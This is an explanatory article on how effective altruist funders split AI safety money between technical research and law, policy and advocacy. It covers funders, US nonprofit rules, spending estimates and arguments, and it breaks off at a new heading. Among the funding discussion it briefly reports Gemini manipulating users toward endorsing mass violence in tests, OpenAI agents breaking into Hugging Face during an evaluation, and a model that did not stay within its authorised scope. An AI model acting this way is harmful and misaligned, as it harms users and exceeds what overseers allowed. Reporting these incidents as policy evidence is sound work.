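# Funding law and policy work on AI safety within effective altruism

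## The kinds of AI safety work and who pays for them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including global catastrophes. Most of the discussion is about the danger that people might deliberately misuse powerful systems, for instance to design a biological weapon, or that developers might lose control of systems that act on their own. Companies and governments pay for some of this work. Much of the nonprofit work depends on donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping that do the most good per unit of money or time.

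Effective altruists came to AI largely through expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe would be large enough, even slightly reducing its probability can be worth more than a certain but modest benefit elsewhere. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), adds an economic argument. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025) argues that companies collect the rewards of more capable AI at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. Competing firms therefore invest too little in safety, and philanthropy can fill some of the gap. That argument doesn't settle how to divide the money between technical research and law, policy and advocacy, which people in the movement have disagreed about since at least 2022.

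### The range of work

Technical research is work on AI systems themselves to make them behave as intended or to detect when they do not. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, for example, tested whether leading models would talk users into harmful beliefs. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when a user made it directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge gives this account in support of a $500,000 grant to the FAR.AI team, so it is a funder describing its grantee's success.

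Governance research is the study of which laws, norms and institutions would reduce the risks of AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford University, has long done this work. A typical question, given in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (written in the winter of 2020–21), is whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it by favouring development in countries with weaker safety standards.

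Lawyers research questions such as who should pay when an AI system causes damage, or whether antitrust law lets rival companies agree on safety measures. The Institute for Law & AI does this kind of research. Legal work on AI safety also includes litigation. In December 2024, the nonprofit Encode asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

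Policy drafting turns a general idea into text that officials can debate and adopt. Open Philanthropy's chosen precedent comes from nuclear security. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force for which Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report on the control of Soviet weapons. Carter presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. However, Open Philanthropy picked this case because it succeeded, and Carter recalled that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to the foundations' money.

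Advocacy means trying to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a policy. For example, in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Lobbying is advocacy aimed directly at legislation, and it usually includes a policy ask, which is a specific request such as an amendment or a vote. Election spending tries to change who holds office. In the 2026 midterm campaigns, political committees bought advertisements for congressional candidates who favoured AI regulation, while rivals paid for advertisements on the other side.

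The "non-technical" activities in this range have little in common except that they are not technical research. Someone who fears that a badly designed law would make matters worse has reason to hesitate before lobbying for it, but may have reason to fund more research on it. The complaint that rich donors buy political influence applies strongly to campaign advertisements but hardly at all to an article on product liability. Open Philanthropy separated governance research from what it called "practice and influence", the work of getting good ideas implemented.

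Law and policy work also overlaps with technical research. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited applications for "technical AI governance", including computer security for model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. The FAR.AI grant pays for engineering work on tests that the European Union's AI Office could use to enforce the EU's AI Act. Any estimate of how funders divide their money depends on how one classifies such projects.

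### How effective altruists compare causes

Coefficient Giving judges causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance, which many effective altruists call scale, is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money a cause already attracts. Other things being equal, an extra dollar should go further where there is less of it. Tractability is how much philanthropic funding can contribute to further progress.

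Lead poisoning, Coefficient Giving's own example, scores well on all three. About 1 million deaths a year are attributable to it. Before Coefficient and its partners set up a dedicated fund in 2024, philanthropists spent $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1 percent of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria. Progress also seems possible. A 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the country's food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent.

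The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has expressed the three criteria as ratios. Scale is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved, tractability is the percentage points solved for each one-percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one more dollar. When the three are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. An extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase for a field that has $10 million and a 0.1 percent increase for one that has $1 billion.

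Nobody can estimate these ratios for AI safety with much confidence, because the probability of a catastrophe can't be measured directly. Coefficient says that when the final goal is this hard to measure, it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and a ranking of the available opportunities. Individual grants raise the same problem, because the funder has to judge how likely each one is to succeed. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. The funder makes the grant if that clears its funding bar, the expected value it requires of a project, and accepts that most such grants may fail.

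The donor is trying to estimate marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, rather than the average good done per dollar so far. Suppose an advocacy group has spent $2 million and won an important amendment. Its average record is excellent, but if its next $1 million would only pay for a larger office, a newer group with no victories might make better use of the money.

This is why donors care about what others are funding. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, claims, without publishing a calculation, that gifts that fill funding gaps can be several times more valuable than money from existing donors. These gaps include projects that the largest funders are unlikely to pay for in full and projects that can only accept money from certain kinds of donor. EA Funds, which runs pooled funds, adds that people who give on their own tend to find organisations with communications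 staff and established networks, which are disproportionately the ones that least need more money. Both organisations were promoting their own services when they wrote this, but the reasoning is sound.

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) objects that marginal reasoning rewards the wrong behaviour. If donors pay only when a key project would otherwise collapse, an organisation benefits from putting its best work at risk and keeping its weaker work secure, while one that runs lean loses out. Zvi Mowshowitz has evaluated applications for a major AI safety fund three times, so he has seen how applicants respond to funders. A donor should therefore consider how a funding rule will affect organisations' behaviour next year, though the objection does not make average value the right measure.

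### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the online grantmaking platform Manifund. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015, alongside global health, farm animal welfare and other causes, and it usually finds grantees through its own research.

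The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made small, early grants, often to individuals. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds. Its managers closed it in August 2026. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and focuses primarily on technical safety and governance.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, assess the applications. Twelve took part in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Tallinn's stated priorities include restrictions on AI such as liability laws and data centre certification.

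Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes the group as an adviser to people who give more than $1 million a year. Longview also runs its own funds, including the Frontier AI Fund, which supports research, engineering, communications and advocacy. Longview counted US policy advocacy among the underfunded areas it supported in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes grants and does its own policy work and advocacy. Its funding comes from an endowment created by a large gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI pays for the same kinds of work as effective altruist funders, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* page states that it is not affiliated with effective altruism.

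Individual donors matter more than a list of institutions suggests. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving and in 2026 became SFF's second funder. Tallinn funds SFF and, as a member of FLI's board, has a say in its policy positions. Manifund names both men among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026 on which several donors share evaluators. A grantee that lists four funders on its website may therefore depend on money from two people. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the number of donors as they become able to sell their shares, and Mowshowitz expects quite a lot of money from them. They would have a conflict of interest when funding policy work, since the laws in question would govern their employers. The Astralis Foundation, a European funder of AI governance, refuses money from major AI companies and their staff.

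### What US law lets each kind of money do

An organisation's legal form determines how much political work it may do beyond research. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, applies the rules for nonprofits, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) applies the rules for money in federal campaigns.

A 501(c)(3) organisation, named after a section of the tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. The IRS allows a public charity to lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities. Because that test is vague, a charity can instead choose a limit of 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes, plus falling percentages of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million on those purposes may use up to $250,000 of it for lobbying. Nonpartisan research, lawsuits and comments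 on an agency's proposed rules do not count towards the limit, so a charity can do most of the work described above. It may not campaign for or against a candidate at all.

Private foundations, typically funded by one family or company, are also 501(c)(3) organisations, but they face stricter rules. The IRS taxes their lobbying spending heavily enough to deter it. A foundation may still give general support to a charity that lobbies, if it does not earmark the grant for lobbying.

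A 501(c)(4) organisation, or social welfare group, may lobby without a fixed limit to further its mission. It may also do some election work, so long as this is not its primary activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. Someone who saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar pays 65 cents to give a charity a dollar, but a full dollar to give a 501(c)(4) the same amount. For that donor, the 501(c)(4) has to do about one and a half times as much good with each dollar it receives to be the better choice.

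Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Under FEC rules, they must disclose their donors and may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. An individual may give directly to a candidate, up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle.

These rules make some money far more flexible than other money. An AI company employee who moves shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity makes grants on the donor's advice, gets a tax deduction immediately but can no longer use those shares for campaigns. Funders add their own restrictions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund required nonprofit applicants in its 2026 round to have charity status or a sponsor that has it, whereas Lightcone Commons can pay 501(c)(4) groups. Even permitted work can be difficult for a charity to fund. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026),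 the fund's outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about, including grants for work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy, were legally complex for the charity that housed the fund. Over time, he increasingly shaped what he would consider around that charity's constraints.

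## How much money goes to law and policy

No large funder of AI safety publishes a full breakdown of how much it spends on technical work and how much on law, policy and advocacy. People who argue about the balance rely on impressions, partial grant lists and rough estimates, and many of them have a stake in the answer.

### The claim of 2022 and the reply

*The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* (2022), by a doctoral researcher in law, claimed that funding went "overwhelmingly" to technical attempts to instil morals in AI systems. The author pointed to grants, scholarships, fellowships and lists of recommended projects, most of which required or strongly preferred technical proposals. When a reader asked how many people and organisations did technical and non-technical work, the author had no numbers and relied on experience of the movement's events, courses and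 reading lists.

Another commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had given more than $80 million in AI governance grants. That averages about $11 million a year over the seven years since its first AI grants in 2015. The commenter didn't say how much had gone to technical work over the same period, so it is unclear whether governance received most of the money or a small part of it.

The commenter didn't explain what the $80 million included either. The closest thing to a breakdown is Open Philanthropy's list of 37 grants made up to 2020, with a guess at how much of each supported governance. Open Philanthropy put the share above 90 percent for 22 grants, between 35 and 90 percent for four, and below 35 percent for eleven. A 2017 grant to OpenAI was in the middle group, so anywhere from $3.5 million to $9 million of every $10 million could count as governance money. Most of the 22 grants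 in the top group went to universities and think tanks, such as the Center for a New American Security, so "governance" in these years mainly meant research, training and advice.

### An estimate for direct advocacy

In 2025, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that had closed when its funding ran out, looked through public grant lists to estimate the share for "direct advocacy", roughly the work of 501(c)(4) groups that take their case to policymakers themselves. Without doing a full calculation, the former employee put it at under 2 percent of listed grants. Because the lists omit individual donors and some grants, the former employee gave a 90 percent range of 1–15 percent for the true share.

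The best guess of 2.5 percent came from someone else, an unnamed person familiar with the field's funding, whose own range was 1–10 percent. Applied to a total of about $800 million a year, it gives $20 million for advocacy. But the total was also a guess, somewhere between $400 million and $2 billion. The possible amounts are:

| Share going to direct advocacy | If the total is $400M | If the total is $800M | If the total is $2B |
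|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4M | $8M | $20M |
| 2.5% | $10M | $20M | $50M |
| 10% | $40M | $80M | $200M |
| 15% | $60M | $120M | $300M |

The largest amount is 75 times the smallest. Each of these requires both guesses to be at their extremes, so the amounts in the middle of the table are more likely. Still, "$20 million a year" is only an order-of-magnitude guess. The claim that advocacy gets a minor share is much more likely to be right, since even 15 percent would be a minor share. The former employee was urging readers to donate to advocacy groups and so had a reason to prefer a low number, though someone trying to mislead would be unlikely to publish such a wide range.

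### What counts as policy work

The 2.5 percent estimate covers only part of law and policy work. It leaves out governance research, legal scholarship, training for policy careers, and whatever lobbying charities do within their limits. If governance research received three dollars for every dollar of advocacy, the ratio that CAIP's executive director estimated for staff, it would get $60 million of the $800 million, and research and advocacy together would make up 10 percent. At five to one, the staff ratio that the former employee considered more realistic, they would make up 15 percent.

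The total depends on whether spending is classified by organisation or by activity. CAIP drafted model bills and met congressional staff, but it also published research on whistleblowers and on competition with China. Someone counting grants to advocacy groups would include its whole budget. An imaginary think tank might spend $7 million on research, $2 million on briefing officials and $1 million on lobbying. It would add $1 million to a count of lobbying, $3 million to a count of advocacy and $10 million to a count of policy work.

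Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and runs benchmarks, is a real example of this difficulty. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced a $68 million renewal for Epoch over three years. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a governance team at Coefficient Giving, was one of the two grantmakers who recommended it. The grant could count as governance money because of who recommended it, but Epoch's work is neither law nor lobbying. Counting it would add about $23 million a year to the governance total, more than the best guess for all direct advocacy.

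The estimates also depend on which AI problems are counted. Coefficient Giving's AI governance call excluded any work that wasn't likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A study of AI and employment discrimination would usually be called AI policy, but these estimates would not include its funding.

### Funders' totals for 2025 and 2026

Manifund has compiled the most useful recent totals, which the table gives as of 1 November 2026. They cover all of AI safety because Manifund does not separate technical from policy work.

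| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025 from the public lists of two funds, which are incomplete |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 2026 target from a page since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | 2026 is a maximum for all its causes |
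| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Planned total |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 2026 covers the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Money from several donors, some listed here |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which fills urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M | 2025 estimated; 2026 from private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | $10M | $20M | Mainly academic research |
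| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | $7M | $33M | Small grants and new funds; no 2025 figure for GTR |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These sums may count some money twice, when it passes from one funder to another, and they leave out other money. The Future of Life Institute listed eight grants worth $7.08 million for 2025, but grant lists don't include what it spends on its own policy staff. The table also omits Founders Pledge, whose *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports more than $1 million for frontier AI projects in those six months.

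The 2025 sum is well below the $800 million used in the advocacy estimate, which may have included kinds of spending that Manifund doesn't count. If advocacy received $20 million in 2025, that was about 3.5 percent of these funders' money. The same amount would be about 1 percent in 2026, when advocacy would need about $65 million to keep its 3.5 percent share.

Expected totals can change quickly. In an earlier edition, Manifund projected Longview's giving from the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives about $354 million for the year. The November edition instead uses $200 million, a figure from Longview's hiring materials.

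A few of these funders' stated priorities suggest whether they favor governance work. Astralis concentrates on international cooperation in Asia and on safety and governance capacity in Europe, and its grantees include the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. If much of its planned $100 million goes to such groups, Astralis alone will spend more on governance than the best guess for total spending on direct advocacy in 2025. Schmidt Sciences leans towards academic research on trustworthy systems instead.

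Other funders publish little that shows how much they spend on law and policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its 2026 round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, with $31.22 million in the Freedom Track, but these tracks don't correspond to types of work. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety, but it had not published a list of the grants by November.

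### What Coefficient Giving's figures reveal

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the money in both years, so the way it divides its grants has the largest effect on the overall split. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. For a broader portfolio of "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", it reports $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

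If the smaller figures are part of the larger ones, technical research made up 27 percent of the portfolio in 2024 and 45 percent in 2025. "Overwhelmingly technical" would then be wrong for the field's largest funder, at least if the phrase refers to research grants. But much of the rest supports technical work indirectly. Fieldbuilding includes programmes such as MATS, which began by preparing software engineers for careers in AI safety, and security includes protecting AI companies' models from theft.

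Coefficient doesn't say whether the portfolio includes policy. The name suggests that it doesn't, but the same announcement mentions both the grant to Epoch and that Caleb Watney was hired to lead AI policy work in Washington. If policy is included, governance and policy together received at most $194 million in 2025, and probably much less, since that figure also covers security and fieldbuilding. If it isn't, the published totals don't give an upper limit for governance and policy. Subtracting the $351 million from the $409 million in the public lists won't give the answer, because one of the two funds covers catastrophic risks in general and the lists omit some grants.

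The individual grant entries are useful only if someone sorts them by hand, because policy grants are listed together with other AI safety work. In the grant database of Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* programme, a single heading covered $461,069 for Training for Good (which runs a European technology policy fellowship), $140,382 for AI safety bootcamps, and an advocacy grant to Good Ancestors Policy.

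Coefficient Giving could now produce a better figure. In 2026, it divided its policy grantmaking between Watney's US AI policy team and Muehlhauser's team, which was renamed "AI Governance & International Policy". The combined budgets of the two teams would be close to a total for law and policy, although Coefficient Giving would still have to decide whether to count projects such as Epoch.

### Why policy grants are missing from public lists

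Applicants for policy grants often ask funders not to publicise them. An organisation that wants to work with both parties in Congress may not want a visible connection to a billionaire donor or to effective altruism. *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* said in 2022 that people in law and governance were very sensitive to reputational risks, and that press coverage had already hurt the movement's reputation. According to the former CAIP employee, some funders warn that they may leave political advocacy grants off their lists. Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors, partly so that the funds can support confidential projects.

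Some policy money also comes from donors other than Good Ventures. In *lukeprog's quick takes* (2024), Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors. A critic claimed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, including for his own AI governance and policy team. The critic stood by the figure for Open Philanthropy as a whole but accepted that the share could be substantially lower in governance and policy. Counting only Good Ventures' grants is therefore likely to miss more policy work than technical work.

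The effect of the hidden grants on the overall share of funding for direct advocacy depends on how much of that money goes to advocacy. Suppose that $600 million of an $800 million total is public and that 2 percent of the public money, or $12 million, goes to direct advocacy. If 4 percent of the hidden $200 million also goes to advocacy, its share of the total is 2.5 percent. To reach 15 percent, the top of the former employee's range, advocacy would need $108 million of the hidden money, or 54 percent. That is possible if donors hide mainly political grants, but advocacy spending would have to be far higher than the public lists suggest.

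Even a large database can't show how much money goes to policy if its grants lack detail. *Announcing Trace* (2026) introduced Manifund's database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, which covers more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003 and uses rough estimates where exact amounts are unavailable. For AISTOF, Manifund has entered $47 million in total but can itemise only about $4 million (9 percent), so readers can't use those records to divide the other $43 million between technical and policy work.

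Some technical grants are also missing from Coefficient's public records. Its technical team reported more than 200 grants for 2025, while the public list of its main AI fund shows 189. The gap is larger in 2026. Manifund found that Coefficient's database omitted $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million for the technical laboratory Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. These three grants total about as much as the $240.6 million that the main AI fund lists for 2026 so far. Anyone who calculated the 2026 split from that list could easily overstate the share going to policy.

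## Why technical research is said to need law and policy

To decide whether law and policy deserve more money, donors need a reason to think that such work makes AI safer, which even a precise breakdown of funding can't provide. *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* gave one in 2022, arguing from four premises that technical research achieves little unless somebody gets developers to apply the results.

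1. A safety method reduces risk only if developers use it.
2. Without regulation, developers skip safety methods that cost them time or profit.
3. Law can make developers use those methods.
4. Law changes slowly, so the legal and policy work has to start early.

The author concludes that funders of technical research should also fund law and policy work, and suggests separate funds for it. The essay compares the field to people who have 50 years to leave a doomed Earth but spend nearly everything on learning to live on another planet and almost nothing on rockets.

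Hardly anyone disputes that a method has to be used before it can help. Some research can also help by showing legislators or the public that a system is dangerous, but this too depends on politics. The other premises are more open to challenge.

### The evidence from criminal justice

The author bases the claim that developers skip safety on doctoral research into AI in criminal law, especially whether AI-generated intelligence and evidence are reliable and fair. Most of the AI-generated evidence the author examined was deeply flawed. The author, who also had a degree in AI, knew how to fix many of the faults, but learned from the people involved that they knew how too. They left the faults in because an unsafe system is faster and cheaper to build.

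In the author's account, the companies had the knowledge but lacked a reason to use it, which is what the second premise requires. If they had lacked the knowledge, the remedy would have been more technical research. The 2022 essay doesn't name any company or system, or give the number of people the author spoke to, so readers can't tell how common the problem was.

One commenter doubted that recidivism scores, which estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, should count as AI, since logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, can produce them. The author replied that the research also covered more complex tools, and that the point was how organisations behave. That seems fair, but a more important difference is who gets hurt. A company whose flawed software helps to convict an innocent person may lose nothing, whereas an AI system that escaped human control could ruin its developer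 along with everyone else. The developer therefore has a stronger reason to be careful, if its managers believe in the danger and don't expect a rival to take the same risk anyway.

### Do developers adopt safety methods voluntarily?

Developers sometimes adopt safety measures without being legally required to. Google changed Gemini after FAR.AI's tests, though no law made it do so. Developers also adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI developed the technique, and it spread because it also made models more useful. The premise that developers need legal pressure concerns methods that delay a release or make the product less profitable, so this technique doesn't really contradict it.

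AI companies have a worse record on costly methods. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A year later the leaders of the alignment team complained that they had never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose...*, Michael Dickens (2026) describes a similar pattern across the leading companies, arguing that they often do poorly on safety evaluations, lobby against substantive regulation and retract voluntary commitments when development speeds up. He also estimates that investment in making AI more capable is about 100 times investment in alignment. Dickens is a donor and a critic of these companies who wants a global ban on superintelligent AI, but readers can easily check the retracted commitments.

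Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to what the 2022 argument predicts, since the company gave up an expensive precaution because its rivals might not take it.

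OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is evidence against one commenter's prediction that no leading company would ever pause its research to let safety catch up. The commenter was agreeing with sammyboiz (2024), who argued for putting policy first in *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

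These decisions were expensive, and no statute required them. But OpenAI paused only after its systems had attacked another company, and it decides for itself when to resume. By September it also faced a Senate investigation into the break-in, so the threat of law may already have influenced it. Developers do sometimes take expensive precautions without regulation. The argument depends only on the more defensible claim that nobody can rely on all of them to do so, particularly when they are competing.

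### Could one aligned system settle the matter?

A commenter on the 2022 essay objected that most of this would be irrelevant if the first developer to align a very powerful AI used it for a "pivotal act", a single step that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous system. Some alignment researchers hoped this would be possible. The commenter's example was destroying every graphics processor on Earth, since developers train AI on these chips, after which nobody would have to persuade the other developers of anything.

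The commenter admitted that this was a bit of a stretch. Even if the plan is technically possible, the first developer still has to use the alignment method on a system it is racing to finish, so the adoption problem remains for the company that matters most. The plan would also let one company override every government, and a commenter on *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* complained that people had not taken seriously how undemocratic this was.

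The essay's author thought the world might end up with dozens or hundreds of powerful systems and would need some form of governance to keep them in check. Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, also rejects the view that safety is a technical alignment problem and describes it as an ongoing struggle. If he is right, one technical success would solve little of the problem, because people would keep building new systems and finding new uses for them. A donor would need considerable confidence in the pivotal act to justify ignoring law and policy.

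### Can law make developers act?

A law can do what the argument requires only if legislators pass it, its requirements reduce risk, and officials can check that companies comply. Another commenter on the 2022 essay thought it plausible that governments would mainly need to stay out of the way and not add useless rules. Cirstea, in a forum comment, expects a long delay before the concern people express in polls turns into policies or votes, and expects many of the resulting policies to be ineffective or misguided.

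Two recent American bills support the prediction of delay. SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, had more than twice as many supporters as opponents in one poll, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern". It passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Negotiators then removed it after the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against it, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026), a forum post that urges donors to move their money to political advocacy. Neither case shows whether the bill would have reduced risk.

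Good laws are also hard to write without technical knowledge. A law requiring companies to build only aligned systems would achieve little until somebody could tell an aligned system from a dangerous one. Dickens argued similarly in a 2024 analysis of where to donate that the less researchers know about alignment, the less likely finely tuned rules are to have the right effect. He took this as a reason to pass blunt rules quickly, but someone who distrusts blunt rules could equally take it as a reason to do the research first, especially because a bad law could do harm.

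Laws also don't reach every country. The commenter who worried about useless rules also argued that governments probably can't slow AI down everywhere, so slowing it down in some places could easily make things worse. In another forum discussion, a sceptic of an international ban noted that even a small laboratory like DeepSeek, in China, makes powerful models, and that governments had failed at the easier task of keeping nuclear weapons from North Korea.

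How much this matters depends on what the law requires. A long pause in one country gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, but a rule that adds 2 percent to the cost of developing a model helps them very little. Most of the leading companies are based in the United States, so American law can bind them directly, and export controls on chips can affect developers elsewhere. But governments can reverse such measures. *Stop donating to AI safety research* lists the Trump administration's decision to allow exports of H20 and H200 chips to China as a policy loss.

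### Is slow law a reason to start early?

The 2022 essay uses three English cases about slavery to show how slowly law develops. Cartwright's case (1569) dealt with what makes someone a slave. It influenced Shanley v Harvey (1763), decided 194 years later, which held that a slave could inherit wealth. That decision in turn affected Forbes v Cochrane (1824), decided 61 years after it, on who could be enslaved at all. The essay argues that if society will need AI safety laws in 50 years, the work can't wait 45 years.

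Courts move slowly partly because they have to wait for someone to bring the right dispute. Legislatures can move much faster, as Congress did with the Nunn-Lugar Act. But Ash Carter's task force had finished its study before drafting of the act began, so the example still supports doing the research before the political opportunity arrives.

The slowness of law can also be a reason to spend less on it. If a useful body of AI law takes 15 years to develop and dangerous systems are 50 years away, donors can wait. If the systems are five years away, the law will come too late even if work starts today. Starting immediately makes the most difference when the danger is a little more than 15 years away. The essay looks as far ahead as the year 2200. Dickens, in 2024, thought it unlikely but not unthinkable that AI would transform the world within five years. Someone who expects it that soon should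 prefer quick work, such as amending a bill already before a legislature, to building up case law over decades.

### What the next dollar should buy

Weaker versions of the premises still hold after these objections. Not all developers can be relied on, and law can sometimes make a difference. That is enough to show that AI safety needs both technical and non-technical work, but not to show which of them should get a donor's next dollar.

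The 2022 essay does not estimate the probabilities or costs needed to compare technical research with policy work. In a hypothetical case where researchers have a 20 percent chance of finding a safety method in time and developers have a 50 percent chance of adopting it if it exists, the chance of success is 10 percent. Raising the chance of finding a method by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to the chance of success, while raising the chance of adoption by one point adds only 0.2. But if each one-point increase costs $100 million through research and $10 million through policy work, spending $100 million adds 0.5 points to the chance of success through research and 2 points through policy work.

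Donors who lack such estimates often rely on neglectedness instead. In another illustration, returns are assumed to be logarithmic, so each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. If a field's budget is *x* and the good it does is *a* × ln(*x*), where *a* measures how promising the field is, the next dollar does *a*/*x* of good. Direct advocacy gets $20 million a year, the best guess from the previous section, and the other $780 million is treated as technical research for simplicity. If the two fields are equally promising, the next dollar does 780/20, or 39, times as much good in advocacy as in technical research.

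The assumption that advocacy and research are "equally promising" is a large one. It means that spending $20 million to double the advocacy budget would do as much good as spending $780 million to double the research budget. The table shows the results if research is more promising.

| Good from doubling research, relative to doubling advocacy | Where the next dollar does more good | Best split of $800M |
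|---|---|---|
| The same | Advocacy, by 39 times | $400M advocacy, $400M research |
| 10 times as much | Advocacy, by 3.9 times | $73M advocacy, $727M research |
| 39 times as much | No difference | $20M advocacy, $780M research |
| 100 times as much | Research, by 2.6 times | $8M advocacy, $792M research |

If returns are logarithmic, the best split divides money in proportion to how promising each field is. A funder who thinks research is 39 times as promising as advocacy should leave advocacy's budget at $20 million. The smaller field's advantage shrinks as money moves into it. If funders shifted $60 million from research to advocacy, the budgets would be $720 million and $80 million, and the ratio would fall from 39 to 9. The ratio is also lower if the smaller category is defined more broadly. At the higher of the earlier estimates, governance research and advocacy together receive $120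 million, which leaves $680 million for everything else and a ratio of 5.7.

Logarithmic returns may be the wrong assumption for lobbying, because the other side is spending too. According to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which the post treats as the largest safety group of its legal type, spent $310,000. Another $1 million would more than quadruple the Action Fund's lobbying. But if influence depended on each side's share of total spending, that $1 million would only raise the group's share from 0.3 to 1.3 percent, and the next $1 million would add about one point more. Starting from a tiny budget would then give the group almost no advantage. The real returns probably fall between these two assumptions, since legislators also listen to voters and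 experts, and other safety groups lobby as well.

### The case for putting policy first

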